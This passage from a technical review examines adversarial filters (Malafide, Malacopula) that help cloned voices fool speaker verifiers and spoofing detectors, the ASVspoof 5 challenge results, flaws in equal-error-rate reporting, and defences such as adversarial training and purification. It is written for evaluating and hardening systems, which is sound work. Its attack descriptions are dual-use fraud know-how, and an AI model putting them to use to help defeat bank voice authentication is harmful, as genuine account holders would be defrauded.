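$$x'=\sum_{k=1}^{K}x^{k}*(w\odot c_k)$$

Here $*$ denotes filtering, $c_k$ holds the weights of branch $k$, and $w$ is a fixed triangular window that reduces the weights towards the ends of each filter. The attack then divides the output by its loudest sample.

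With one branch, Malacopula is a linear filter like Malafide, which can only strengthen, weaken or delay frequencies already present in the speech. The higher powers in the other branches create new frequencies. For example, cubing a 200 Hz tone adds a tone at 600 Hz. Malacopula can therefore add features of the target's voice that the clone lacks.

The attacker computes a separate filter for each pairing of a target speaker and a synthesiser. The weights are chosen to maximise the cosine similarity between the embedding of the filtered spoof and that of a real recording of the target. Todisco and colleagues computed the gradients on one verifier, CAM++, used a second, ECAPA-TDNN, to choose the best filter from training, and tested on a third, ERes2Net. They call the attacker's optimisation "adversarial training", another use of the term that is unrelated to hardening a model.

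On the ASVspoof 2019 data, Malacopula raised the rate at which spoofs passed each of the three verifiers, most for CAM++. It had less effect with some synthesisers that already fooled the verifiers. Unlike the Malafide experiments, these did not set aside some spoofs for testing, so the results are better evidence of transfer between verifiers than of transfer to new sentences.

The filter also distorted the speech noticeably. AASIST detected the filtered spoofs more easily than the unfiltered ones for almost every synthesiser. An automatic predictor of listeners' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, typically gave the spoofs scores of 3 to 4 before filtering and between 1 and 2 after it. Todisco and colleagues warn that the distortion resembles background or channel noise, so a detector might miss it in recordings less clean than the studio speech they used.

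### How the organisers built the test

ASVspoof 5 provided such recordings. The organisers describe it in three papers with the main title *ASVspoof 5*. Wang, Delgado and colleagues report the rankings in the 2024 paper, describe how they built the database in the 2025 paper, and analyse the entries in the 2026 paper.

The bona fide speech comes from volunteers who read audiobooks at home on their own equipment. There are almost 2,000 speakers, compared with about 100 in earlier editions. No speaker or attack appears in more than one of the three sets.

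| Set | Speakers | Bona fide recordings | Spoofed recordings | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 text-to-speech systems |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 text-to-speech or voice-conversion systems |
| Evaluation, Track 1 | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 9 synthesisers and 7 adversarial attacks |

Track 1 tested detectors alone. Track 2 tested combined systems on a subset of the same evaluation data, which left out compression formats not used in telephony. In the closed condition, entrants could train only on the official data, plus VoxCeleb2 for the speaker verifier in Track 2. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and pre-trained speech models, as long as these did not overlap with the evaluation data.

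The experts who supplied the development and evaluation spoofs could tune their synthesisers against four substitute models: an ECAPA-TDNN verifier and three detectors (AASIST, RawNet2 and an LCNN). They uploaded up to 500 spoofs per round, received error rates and adjusted their systems. Three of the five contributors raised the substitutes' error rates in this way, though Wang and colleagues describe the use of the substitutes as modest.

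The organisers also tried to remove the shortcuts that had weakened earlier editions. In the development and evaluation sets, they equalised peak volume, randomly trimmed silence at each end, and cut each recording to between four and ten seconds. They left the training set unchanged to encourage entrants to find cues that don't depend on these shortcuts. They also passed the evaluation recordings through a range of formats, from telephone codecs to MP3 and Encodec.

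### What the filters did to the baseline systems

All three Malafide-only attacks use filters of 1,025 weights computed against an AASIST detector. The three Malacopula-only attacks target CAM++, which the organisers chose because it differs from their baseline verifier, an ECAPA-TDNN. These attacks therefore test whether a filter computed against one verifier transfers to another. One attack, A30, applies both types of filter in turn.

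The table shows how each attack affected the baselines. The first three result columns give EERs in per cent, with the verifier tested on target speakers against spoofs. The last two give the a-DCF, the cost measure for combined systems introduced earlier (lower is better). One baseline fuses ECAPA-TDNN with AASIST, and the other is a single network.

| Attack | Verifier | RawNet2 | AASIST | Fused system | Single network |
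|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A17, text-to-speech | 44.64 | 22.58 | 16.44 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| A18, A17 with Malafide | 34.28 | 57.64 | 50.02 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| A30, A17 with both filters | 41.12 | 42.26 | 42.85 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| A22, text-to-speech | 27.52 | 24.50 | 17.63 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| A31, A22 with Malacopula | 37.14 | 33.22 | 27.48 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| A25, voice conversion | 9.96 | 29.78 | 21.01 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
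| A32, A25 with Malacopula | 29.30 | 29.78 | 19.50 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| A26, voice conversion | 15.77 | 41.95 | 31.35 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| A27, A26 with Malacopula | 34.68 | 38.85 | 27.60 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| A20, A12 with Malafide | 35.82 | 46.95 | 33.70 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| A23, A09 with Malafide | 27.13 | 30.35 | 32.78 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| All 16 attacks together | 32.11 | 36.04 | 29.12 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Malafide raised AASIST's EER from 16% on A17 to 50%, which is no better than guessing. It raised RawNet2's EER just as sharply, although RawNet2 was not the target. AASIST builds on RawNet2's encoder, which probably helps the attack transfer. The filter also weakened the speech's match with the speaker, and the verifier's EER fell by about ten points.

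In A30, adding Malacopula to the same spoofs restored most of the match but lowered AASIST's EER from 50% to 43%. Each filter partly reversed the other's effect. The organisers applied the filters one after the other, and optimising both goals together might have produced a better compromise.

The Malacopula filter alone raised the verifier's EER in all three cases. It had the most effect on voice conversion, where the unfiltered spoofs were weak. A25 barely fooled the verifier without the filter, which tripled the verifier's EER. Todisco and colleagues had found that the filter made spoofs easier for AASIST to detect. That was also true for A26 and A25, but AASIST's EER on A22 rose from 18% to 27%.

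The fused baseline had a lower a-DCF on A18 than on A17, but this doesn't show that Malafide helps the defender, because the system's detector contributed almost nothing. Over the whole evaluation set, the verifier alone had an a-DCF of 0.687 and the fused system had 0.681. Attacking a detector that the system effectively ignores can only make the attacker's speech less similar to the target speaker's.

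A20 and A23 can't be fairly compared with their unfiltered versions, A12 and A09, because those appear only in the development set, which has no codecs. Wang and colleagues describe A23 as the one Malafide attack that raised the verifier's EER, from 16.97% to 27.13%. But the verifier also had a higher error rate on ordinary human impostors in the evaluation set (5.22%, compared with 1.88% in the development set), and its EER was 30.74% on A21, a variant of A09 with no adversarial filter. The change of test set alone could therefore explain the rise.

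The baseline detectors did worst on A19, an attack with no adversarial perturbation. A19 uses MaryTTS, an older program that joins snippets of the target's real speech. RawNet2 had an EER of 63.75% on this attack and AASIST had 59.99%. A19 also fooled the verifier more often than any other attack. All eight training attacks are neural text-to-speech systems, so the detectors had no examples of this older method to learn from.

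### The filtered speech sounded worse

The database paper also contains evidence that these filters are easy to notice. The organisers ran a predictor of listeners' ratings, which had not been trained to detect spoofs, on every recording. They then calculated its EER as a spoofing detector, assuming that bona fide speech sounds better.

This quality predictor had EERs between 0.80% and 12.97% on the seven adversarial attacks, lower than both baseline detectors on every one. Its EER on A17 was 43.07% without a filter, 9.16% with Malafide and 3.37% with both filters. Over all 16 attacks together, its EER was 26.55%, compared with 29.12% for AASIST. It was nearly useless against the best unfiltered synthesisers, whose speech sounded about as good as the volunteers'.

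These attacks therefore defeated detectors that missed a large loss of audio quality. A fraudster may not care about that loss if no person will hear the audio, but a defender can use it as a cue. To avoid this, an attacker could add a quality term to the search, much as ABTN uses a speaker penalty to preserve the voice. The seven attacks in the test do not show how much weaker the filters would be with that constraint.

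### What the entrants achieved

Most entrants did much better than the baselines. Track 1 ranks detectors by minDCF, which is the share of spoofs accepted plus 1.9 times the share of bona fide recordings rejected, at the threshold that minimizes this sum. A system that accepts everything scores 1.

| Track and condition | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1, closed | minDCF 0.711, EER 29.12% | minDCF 0.244, EER 8.61% |
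| Track 1, open | – | minDCF 0.075, EER 2.59% |
| Track 2, closed | a-DCF 0.574 | a-DCF 0.281 |
| Track 2, open | – | a-DCF 0.076 |

The gap between the conditions comes mainly from self-supervised front ends, which the leading open-condition entries used and the leading closed-condition entries did not. The leading entries also combined several models. Team T45 won both open conditions, with six fused detectors in Track 1 and 12 detectors plus one verifier in Track 2.

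In the closed condition of Track 1, Malafide made A17 substantially harder to detect for the better half of the entries. Malacopula did less harm, and the winning detector even did better when the spoofs carried it. In Track 2, which includes a verifier that spoofs can attack, adding Malacopula to A26, or both filters to A17, raised the median a-DCF by more than 0.1.

In the open condition, text-to-speech, voice conversion and adversarial attacks were much closer in difficulty than in the closed condition, though the adversarial attacks generally remained the hardest group. In Track 2, A18 was the easiest of the adversarial attacks and A30 the hardest. A28, an unfiltered copy of the public YourTTS system, was the hardest attack overall in both tracks, with a minDCF of 0.33 in Track 1. MaryTTS, the hardest attack in the closed condition, was one of the easiest in the open condition.

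Compression caused as much trouble as the filters. Among the top half of Track 1 entries in the open condition, the median minDCF was 0.26 for speech compressed with Encodec and below 0.2 for every other format. Wang and colleagues point out that neural codecs such as Encodec rebuild speech much as a synthesiser does, so bona fide recordings compressed with them can contain the same traces as spoofs.

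T45's winning detector would also have failed at the threshold that the organisers set in advance. That threshold, −0.64, assumed that scores were log-likelihood ratios, but T45's scores ran from 0 to 1. Every recording passed, including the spoofs, so the detection cost was 1. Converting the scores with $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$ removed most of the problem. Team T27, which had calibrated its scores, had a cost of 0.138 at the preset threshold, compared with 0.094 at the best one.

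### Did any entrant use adversarial training?

Wang and colleagues list the training recipes of 16 leading entries, and none includes adversarial training. The teams altered their training data by adding noise and reverberation, applying codecs, changing speed and pitch, and masking parts of the spectrogram. The lists are brief, so they may omit adversarial training that a team used. The published challenge results therefore give no evidence on whether adversarial training helps.

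Half of the listed recipes include RawBoost, which distorts training speech using the same mathematical model as Malacopula: parallel branches that each raise the signal to a power and filter it. RawBoost's distortions are random, though, rather than computed against a detector. It is the filter-based equivalent of training on random noise, which did not protect the speaker identification models.

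Random filters may help more than random noise. A filter has a few hundred or a few thousand weights, while a waveform perturbation has tens of thousands of independent samples, so random draws cover the possible filters more fully than the possible perturbations. The teams that used RawBoost also differed in their networks, pre-trained models and other training data, so their rankings can't isolate its effect.

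Adversarial training against filters would replace the random draw with a search:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{bona fide}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\text{bona fide})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{spoofed}}\Big[\max_{m\in M}L\big(f_\theta(x*m),\text{spoofed}\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the set of allowed filters, for example those with a central weight of 1 and a limit on the others. A developer could compute one filter for a group of spoofs from the same synthesiser, which takes less computation than a separate perturbation for each recording. An echo is also a filter, so the developer should apply random filters to bona fide speech too, to avoid the shortcut that arises when only the spoofs are altered.

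### The best results in 2026

T45's challenge entries still have the best results in the organisers' 2026 analysis, with an EER of 2.59% in Track 1 and an a-DCF of 0.076 in Track 2. Neither Dao and colleagues' detector nor Kurnaz and colleagues' best combined system beat them. The organisers also trained a wav2vec 2.0 detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof training sets, and the best combination gave an EER of 9.06%.

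Four of the top five open-condition teams in Track 1 agreed to run their systems on older data. The table shows the range of their EERs, in per cent, on samples of 3,000 bona fide and 3,000 spoofed recordings.

| Test data | Lowest EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30 | 4.33 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.40 | 12.30 |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.27 | 26.63 |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 13.13 | 25.57 |
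| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.63 | 14.87 |
| In-the-Wild | 6.85 | 14.71 |

None of this older data contains Malafide or Malacopula. The 2019 attacks are also much less advanced than those in ASVspoof 5. The AASIST model that Panariello and colleagues attacked had an EER of 0.71% on the 2019 data before they applied a filter. Systems that coped with new synthesisers, new codecs and adversarial filters within one collection of audiobooks still misclassified a tenth to a quarter of recordings from other collections. Good performance on the adversarial part of ASVspoof 5 therefore doesn't show that a detector is generally robust.

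### A fixed test and an attacker who adapts

Teams enter ASVspoof by uploading a score for each recording. The organisers never receive the models, so they can't compute an adversarial filter against any particular entry, and every team faces the same audio. This makes the comparison fair and easy to run. It also means every adversarial attack in the set is a transfer attack on the entrants, built using AASIST or CAM++ before any team submitted scores.

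The official training data contained no adversarial examples, so a detector that rejects A18 has generalised to a manipulation absent from that data. The challenge is also a better guide than a white-box test to how well a detector would resist an outsider limited to transfer attacks.

Attacks computed against one detector can be far from the worst case for another. In 2023, Panariello and colleagues tested a self-supervised detector that had an EER of 1.01% on unfiltered spoofs. A filter of 1,025 weights computed against AASIST, the length and target of ASVspoof 5's Malafide attacks, lowered the EER to 0.15%. A filter of the same length computed against the self-supervised detector itself raised it to 12.30%. Both results come from one detector on one data set, and a test like ASVspoof 5 would have included only the first.

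The strong open-condition results are therefore limited evidence of how well those detectors would withstand filters computed on them. They may also overstate robustness to an attacker who has no access to the detector. Most of the leading open-condition entries use wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, and an attacker in 2026 would probably build the substitute on one of those public models instead of AASIST.

The set will also become a weaker test over time. The organisers have released the data, so developers can study the seven adversarial attacks and choose models that handle them. A detector could improve its score by learning to recognise the traces these filters leave, without becoming harder to attack.

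An adaptive version would not be hard to run, because the code for both filters is public. The developer of a finished detector could compute new Malafide filters against it on half of the evaluation spoofs and test them on the other half, as Panariello and colleagues did. For a combined system, the developer should optimise the filters to raise the fused score. The developer should also try several filter lengths and starting points, since the 2023 searches missed stronger filters. The next step should be to run PGD on the waveform, because a filter can produce only a small share of the changes an attacker could make. Organisers who wanted the same evidence for a whole challenge would have to ask teams for working models instead of scores.

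## What does robustness cost in equal error rate, and what does that rate hide?

Most published results for speaker verifiers and spoofing detectors are equal error rates (EERs). Researchers usually recompute the EER for each attack, which resets the decision threshold to fit the attacked recordings. A bank using such a system keeps its threshold fixed during an attack, so its actual error rates can differ greatly from the published EER.

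### A threshold that moves after the attack

Suppose a bank tests its spoofing detector on 1,000 bona fide and 1,000 spoofed recordings and sets the threshold where it rejects 20 bona fide recordings and accepts 20 spoofed ones, an EER of 2%. An attacker then perturbs the spoofs, and 400 of them now score above the threshold. A researcher who recomputes the EER on the attacked scores raises the threshold until the two error rates are equal again, at 15%.

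| Threshold | Bona fide rejected | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's, before the attack | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| The bank's, after the attack | 20 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Recomputed after the attack | 150 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 |

The published EER would rise from 2% to 15% under attack, but 40% of the perturbed clones would get past the bank's system. To use the threshold that gives the 15% EER, the bank would need labelled examples of the attack in advance, and it would turn away 150 of every 1,000 genuine callers, even on days without attacks.

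The gap follows from the way the EER is built. As the threshold $t$ rises, the share of rejected bona fide speech $R(t)$ grows and the share of accepted spoofs $A(t)$ shrinks, and the EER is the value at which they cross. At any threshold, therefore,

$$\min\big(R(t),A(t)\big)\;\le\;\text{EER}\;\le\;\max\big(R(t),A(t)\big)$$

An attack that alters only spoofs leaves $R$ at 2% in the example, so the recomputed EER can't exceed the share of spoofs that the bank accepts, and it can be much smaller. If the attacked EER is 15%, the bank could be accepting anywhere from 15% to 100% of the spoofs, depending on how many score between the old threshold and the new one.

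Some attacks make the gap as wide as possible. Suppose that the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, one of the three that Kawa and colleagues used, moves all 1,000 spoofs to just above the bank's threshold, so the bank accepts every one. A researcher who recomputes the EER can raise the threshold slightly, reject nearly all of them again and report about 2%, as if there had been no attack.

When an attack perturbs only the spoofs, the attacked EER is a lower limit on the share of spoofs that get through at the threshold set before the attack. A high attacked EER is therefore solid evidence of a weakness, but a low one doesn't show that few spoofs get through. Adversarial training also shifts a model's scores, so the hardened and undefended models each need their own threshold.

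### Pooling hides the worst attack

A detector normally faces several kinds of spoof, and a single EER for all of them depends on their proportions in the test set. Suppose a test set has ten attacks with 100 spoofs each, and at the bank's threshold the detector accepts one spoof from each of nine attacks and 60 from the tenth. The pooled acceptance rate is 6.9%, but a fraudster who has found the tenth attack will use only that one and succeed 60% of the time.

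Wang and Hansen (2024), in *Toward Improving Synthetic Audio Spoofing Detection Robustness via Meta-learning and Disentangled Training*, report a pooled EER of 1.67% for their undefended detector, a variant of RawNet2, on the ASVspoof 2019 logical access evaluation set. Its EERs for the 13 spoofing methods ranged from 0.06% to 3.52% and averaged about 1.4%. The average is lower than the pooled EER because each method's EER is computed with its own threshold, whereas a bank must use one threshold for all methods. By the inequality above, the detector accepts at least 3.52% of the spoofs from the hardest method at the pooled threshold, more than twice the pooled EER.

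With perturbations, the attacker can also choose a different attack for each recording. If one attack fools a detector on 20 of 100 recordings and another fools it on a different 20, their average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 40%.

### Clean and attacked performance side by side

The table below compares the earlier studies of adversarial training with the first one on speaker verification, *Adversarial Regularization for End-to-End Robust Speaker Verification* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2019). All figures are percentages. Each arrow runs from the undefended to the hardened model, and training steps are in brackets. An attack counts as adaptive if its design accounts for the particular defence.

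| Study and model | Measure | Clean | Attacked | Attack and budget | Test steps | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Guo and colleagues, verifier | EER | 4.87 → 3.95 | 11.89 → 8.31 | FGSM, acoustic features | 1 (1) | No |
| Jati and colleagues, identification | Accuracy | 94 → 92 | 0 → 43 | PGD, waveform, 0.002 | 100 (10) | No |
| Pal and colleagues, identification, PGD-10 training | Accuracy | 99.55 → 97.30 | 0 → 75.55 | PGD, waveform, 0.002 | 40 (10) | No |
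| Joshi and colleagues, identification | Accuracy | 100.0 → 97.2 | 2.3 → 90.3 | BIM, waveform, 0.001 | Several | No |
| Mousavi and colleagues, identification, wav2vec 2.0 | Accuracy | 87.6 → 83.6 | 0.5 → 37.7 | Four attacks, energy 30 dB below speech | 50, two restarts (10) | Two of the four |
| Wu and colleagues, SENet detector | Accuracy | 99.97 → 99.75 | 48.32 → 92.40 | PGD, spectrogram, 5 | 10 (10) | No |
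| Kawa and colleagues, LCNN detector | EER | 2.27 → 8.82 | 78.70 → 12.47 | Average of nine attacks, waveform, various | 10 for PGD (10) | No |

Each row supports a comparison of its own before and after figures, but only the rows for Jati and for Pal can be compared directly with each other, because they share the data, the kind of network, the measure and the budget. Joshi and colleagues used the same corpus but a different network, 40 speakers instead of 251 and half the budget. The accuracies for identification and detection have different baselines, because guessing among 251 speakers is right 0.4% of the time, while always answering "spoofed" on Wu and colleagues' data is right about 90% of the time. The two EER rows cover different tasks, and one attack was far weaker than the other.

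Summaries that keep one number per study can be misleading. Das and colleagues report an EER of 4.69% for Liu and colleagues' LCNN detector under white-box attack, which matches the study's weakest attack setting, but the strongest gave 93.1%. They also credit adversarial training with an accuracy of 93.76% for Wu and colleagues' SENet, but that result also used a mean filter.

The increases in equal error rate on clean speech look small in percentage points but larger as counts of mistakes. Pal and colleagues' model went from 0.45% to 2.70%, a sixfold increase. The SENet detector's rate rose by 0.22 points, which on the full development set would mean about 62 errors instead of seven.

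Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose hardening raises the bank's false rejections from 2% to 4% and cuts the share of perturbed clones it accepts from 40% to 10%. If 100 in every 100,000 calls are attacks, the bank stops 30 more frauds and turns away about 2,000 more genuine callers. Hardening is then worthwhile if a successful fraud costs the bank more than about 67 false rejections. If only ten in every 100,000 calls are attacks, that threshold rises to nearly 670. The EER can't capture this difference because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

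### Adversarial examples can also lower the clean error

Robustness doesn't always cost clean performance. The verifier in the first row made fewer errors on ordinary speech after training on perturbed speech, and the authors had two ways of computing the perturbations. One was FGSM. The other, local distributional smoothness (LDS), needs no label and looks for the small change that most alters the model's output probabilities:

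$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Both versions use the perturbed recordings for regularisation, adding a penalty that discourages the network from fitting the quirks of its training data.

On the original test set, the FGSM version lowered the EER by 18.89% in relative terms, from 4.87% to about 3.95%, and the LDS version lowered it by 5.54%. On the attacked test set, the relative reductions were 30.11% and 22.12%. Part of the gain under attack comes from better verification even without an attack. The attack added 7.0 points to the undefended model's EER and still added about 4.4 points to the FGSM-trained model's.

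Much of the clean gain that Wang, Guo and colleagues report probably comes from their data. TIMIT is a small corpus of 630 Americans reading ten sentences each, and a network overfits easily on so little speech. Their robustness test was also weak, since it used only FGSM attacks, which perturbed features instead of the waveform, as Jati and colleagues note.

Wang and Hansen aimed to improve performance on clean audio by using perturbed spoofs as extra training data, hoping the detector would generalise better to unseen synthesisers. The idea is plausible because a perturbation works against whatever cue the detector currently relies on, somewhat as a new synthesiser might lack a trace that older ones left. Each batch contained four bona fide recordings and two spoofs from each of the six training attacks. PGD perturbed only the 12 spoofs.

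The effect depended on the perturbation budget, measured here per waveform sample.

| Training budget | EER on ordinary spoofs (%) |
|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 1.67 |
| 0.0001 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.33 |
| 0.002 | 1.142 |
| 0.003 | 1.43 |
| 0.004 | 1.55 |
| 0.01 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.06 |

Wang and Hansen suggest that the smallest perturbations were too weak to teach the network anything and that the largest blurred the differences between real and spoofed speech. The curve is hard to interpret because they describe an attack of 12 steps of 0.0001 that starts from the clean recording, so no sample can move by more than 0.0012. If they used those settings throughout, the five largest budgets all produced the same perturbations, and the differences between 1.142% and 2.06% are chance variation between training runs. The curve's smooth shape suggests that they adjusted the step size, but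 they don't say so.

In the full system, which adds an attention module, a different classification loss and a meta-learning loss, the adversarial examples helped much less, lowering the EER from 0.99% to 0.87%. The evaluation set has 7,355 bona fide recordings, so the number wrongly rejected fell from about 73 to about 64. The EER improved for nine of the 13 spoofing methods and got worse for four, rising from 0.24% to 0.75% for one of them.

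Every reported result is also the best of three training runs. The baseline figure in the budget comparison is the evaluation-set EER, so Wang and Hansen seem to have picked the best budget on the test data. These choices favour low error rates, which matters most for a difference as small as nine recordings. The larger drop from 1.67% to 1.142% is better evidence that adversarial examples helped. Self-supervised front ends helped far more on this data set, where one detector in Wang and Hansen's comparison reached 0.23%.

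### Separate statistics for clean and perturbed speech

The perturbed recordings passed through their own normalisation layers. Wang and Hansen took this design from work on image recognition by Xie and co-workers. Batch normalisation rescales each feature $h$ inside the network so that its values stay in a convenient range:

$$\hat h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and the network keeps running averages of them for later use. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned.

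An attack shifts features systematically in one direction, and a tiny change to the waveform can grow from layer to layer. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean speech, and a mean of 3 with the same spread on perturbed speech. A batch with equal amounts of both has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8. Normalised with these numbers, a clean value of 1 becomes −0.28, and clean speech sits off centre in a narrower range. The following layers receive two displaced clusters, and the stored averages are wrong for ordinary calls, which are nearly all of the system's work. With separate normalisation layers, both kinds of speech are centred at 0, and the network can learn from perturbed speech without distorting how it handles clean speech.

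In use, the detector keeps the main normalisation layers and discards the auxiliary ones. Writing $c$ for the main layers, $a$ for the auxiliary ones and $\theta$ for all the weights they share, the training objective is in outline

$$\min_{\theta,c,a}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{\theta,c}(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_{\theta,a}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

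When an attacker sends perturbed audio, the deployed detector computes $f_{\theta,c}(x+\delta)$, which appears in neither training term. The shared weights may carry over some resistance, but the training doesn't require it. Keeping the auxiliary layers instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the bank can't know which calls contain a perturbation.

Wang and Hansen report no results under attack, and by "robustness" they mostly mean performance on unfamiliar synthesisers. They also did not train a version with shared statistics, so it is unclear whether the separate layers explain why their clean EER improved while Jati and colleagues' clean accuracy dropped by two points at the same nominal budget.

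### Why a better clean EER says nothing about the worst case

A detector with threshold $t$ keeps rejecting a spoof $x$ under every allowed perturbation only if

$$t-s(x)\;>\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[s(x+\delta)-s(x)\big]$$

where $s$ is the score. The left side is the spoof's distance below the threshold, and the right side is the most that an attacker can add. The clean EER depends only on scores for unaltered recordings, so it contains no information about the right side.

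Suppose a detector scores a typical spoof 2 points below the threshold, and an attacker can raise the score by 1 point. The detector still rejects the spoof. After retraining, the detector scores the same spoof 4 points below the threshold, which lowers the clean EER. But the attacker can now raise the score by 10 points, enough for the detector to accept the spoof.

Jati and colleagues' Lipschitz-regularised model had the best clean accuracy in its comparison but no robustness to PGD. Their undefended model failed completely even when the perturbation was 40 dB quieter than the speech and the audio scored above 4 on PESQ.

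### What a credible worst-case figure needs

A tester should set the threshold on clean development recordings before computing any attack, and report how much genuine speech the system rejects at that threshold. The spoofs should come from synthesis systems absent from the training data. Spoofs from an unfamiliar synthesiser tend to score close to the threshold already, so a smaller perturbation is enough to push them over it.

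The attack should change the waveform, since that is what a caller can send, and the tester should compute a new attack against the finished model. It needs more steps than the training attack, in case the model has only learned to resist a short search. The steps must also be large enough to explore the perturbation budget, and Wang and Hansen's 12 steps of 0.0001 were too small.

Restarts matter because a search can get stuck. If a random starting point leads to a successful perturbation 30% of the time for some recording, a single run will usually fail and make the recording look safe, but at least one of ten runs will succeed with probability $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%.

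Several kinds of limit are also necessary. A limit of 0.002 per sample over four seconds of audio (64,000 samples) allows a total energy of $64{,}000\times0.002^2=0.256$. An attacker limited only by that total energy could change about 100 samples by 0.05 each, 25 times the per-sample limit used in training. Filters such as Malafide fit neither limit because they alter the whole signal in a coordinated way.

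The tester then combines the attacks recording by recording. For $N$ spoofs and a fixed threshold $t^*$, the figure to report is

$$\hat A=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{j}\,s(x_i+\delta_{i,j})>t^*\Big]$$

where $j$ runs over every attack and restart, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts a recording once if any attempt got it through. Mousavi and colleagues scored their identification models in this way across four attacks. Even so, $\hat A$ is a lower limit on the true worst case, because a stronger attack might succeed where all of these failed.

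Plotting the result against the budget is an easy way to check the attack. The share of accepted spoofs should approach 100% at a budget large enough to replace the recording, and a fall along the way shows that the attack's search failed, as it did in the attacks on combined systems. Jati and colleagues saw this with FGSM, when their undefended model at first became more accurate as the perturbations grew. They left adaptive attacks to future work, and none of the other studies in the table meets all of these conditions either. Mousavi and colleagues come closest, but they study identification, which involves neither spoofs nor a threshold.

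For a combined system, the tester has to attack the detector, the verifier and the fused score. Most research groups can run the computation. With 1,000 clones, three kinds of attack, ten restarts and 50 steps, the tester needs 1.5 million forward and backward passes through the detector. By comparison, scoring the whole Track 1 evaluation set of ASVspoof 5 once takes about 680,000 forward passes.

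## How do purification, detection and certified bounds compare with adversarial training?

A bank that licenses its speaker verifier or spoofing detector may be unable to retrain it, and a bank that owns its models may not want to pay for adversarial training. Either bank can instead use defences that don't change the model's parameters. It can clean the audio before it reaches the model, average the model's scores over several noisy copies of the recording, or add a network that rejects tampered recordings. Researchers have also derived bounds on how often a model can fail.

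### Rebuilding speech from its context

Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer to restore ordinary VoxCeleb2 recordings after blanking out stretches of time and bands of MFCCs and adding random noise. They used no attacked recordings in training, but hoped the network would rebuild an attacked recording from its context and leave out the perturbation. One pass removes only part of the perturbation, so they chained nine copies of the network in front of the verifier.

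The attacks used five-step BIM against an x-vector verifier and an r-vector verifier, which gets its embeddings from a residual network. The table gives percentage error rates on 1,000 VoxCeleb1 trials, with thresholds set on clean speech.

| Verifier and defence | Impostors accepted under attack | Target speakers rejected under attack | Clean EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-vector, none | 72.30 | 64.29 | 8.87 |
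| r-vector, mean filter | 29.74 | 29.00 | 27.59 |
| r-vector, nine reconstructions | 20.82 | 22.72 | 14.59 |
| x-vector, none | 67.29 | 82.25 | 6.59 |
| x-vector, mean filter | 28.07 | 27.71 | 25.80 |
| x-vector, nine reconstructions | 26.21 | 27.06 | 11.29 |

The mean filter reduced errors under attack, but with it the verifiers made nearly as many errors on clean speech as under attack. Reconstruction did better in both conditions, though it still raised the clean EER by about five points. Fine-tuning the verifiers on reconstructed speech lowered the clean EER to 11.99% for the r-vector system and 8.29% for the x-vector system, but it requires the bank to retrain them.

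The errors a defense adds on clean calls matter more when attacks are rare. Wu and colleagues mixed clean and attacked calls from target speakers in different proportions. Once clean calls outnumbered attacked ones by more than about eight to one, the undefended r-vector verifier rejected fewer target speakers overall than the defended one. A bank would accept some extra rejections to stop fraud, but its clean calls would outnumber attacks by far more than eight to one.

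They also tried an attacker who has the reconstruction network's parameters. On equal numbers of clean and attacked impostor trials, false acceptances rose from 17.75% to 23.14%, which implies that the share of attacked impostors accepted rose from about 21% to about 32%. The defence used nine copies of the network, but the attacker computed the perturbation through only one, a limit that a real attacker would have no reason to accept.

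### Adding noise, with or without removing it

A diffusion model learns to generate speech by reversing a gradual addition of random noise. To purify a recording, the defender adds a little noise to drown the perturbation and then runs the model to remove the noise. The first stage is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the number of noise steps $t$ grows. Removing the noise takes most of the computation, because the model works step by step.

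*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* tests whether removing the noise is necessary. A 50-step momentum BIM attack raised the EER of an ECAPA-TDNN verifier from 1.25% to 69.35%. The attacked audio was then purified either with AudioPure, an existing diffusion method, or with its noise-adding stage alone. The table gives EERs in per cent.

| Noise steps | Noise and removal, clean | Noise and removal, attacked | Noise only, clean | Noise only, attacked |
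|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 5.70 | 5.95 |

Nearly all of the protection came from the noise. Scaling the recording without adding noise left the attacked EER at 69.35%. With one step, the full method took 0.078 seconds per second of audio, including the verifier's processing time, and the noise stage took 0.007 seconds.

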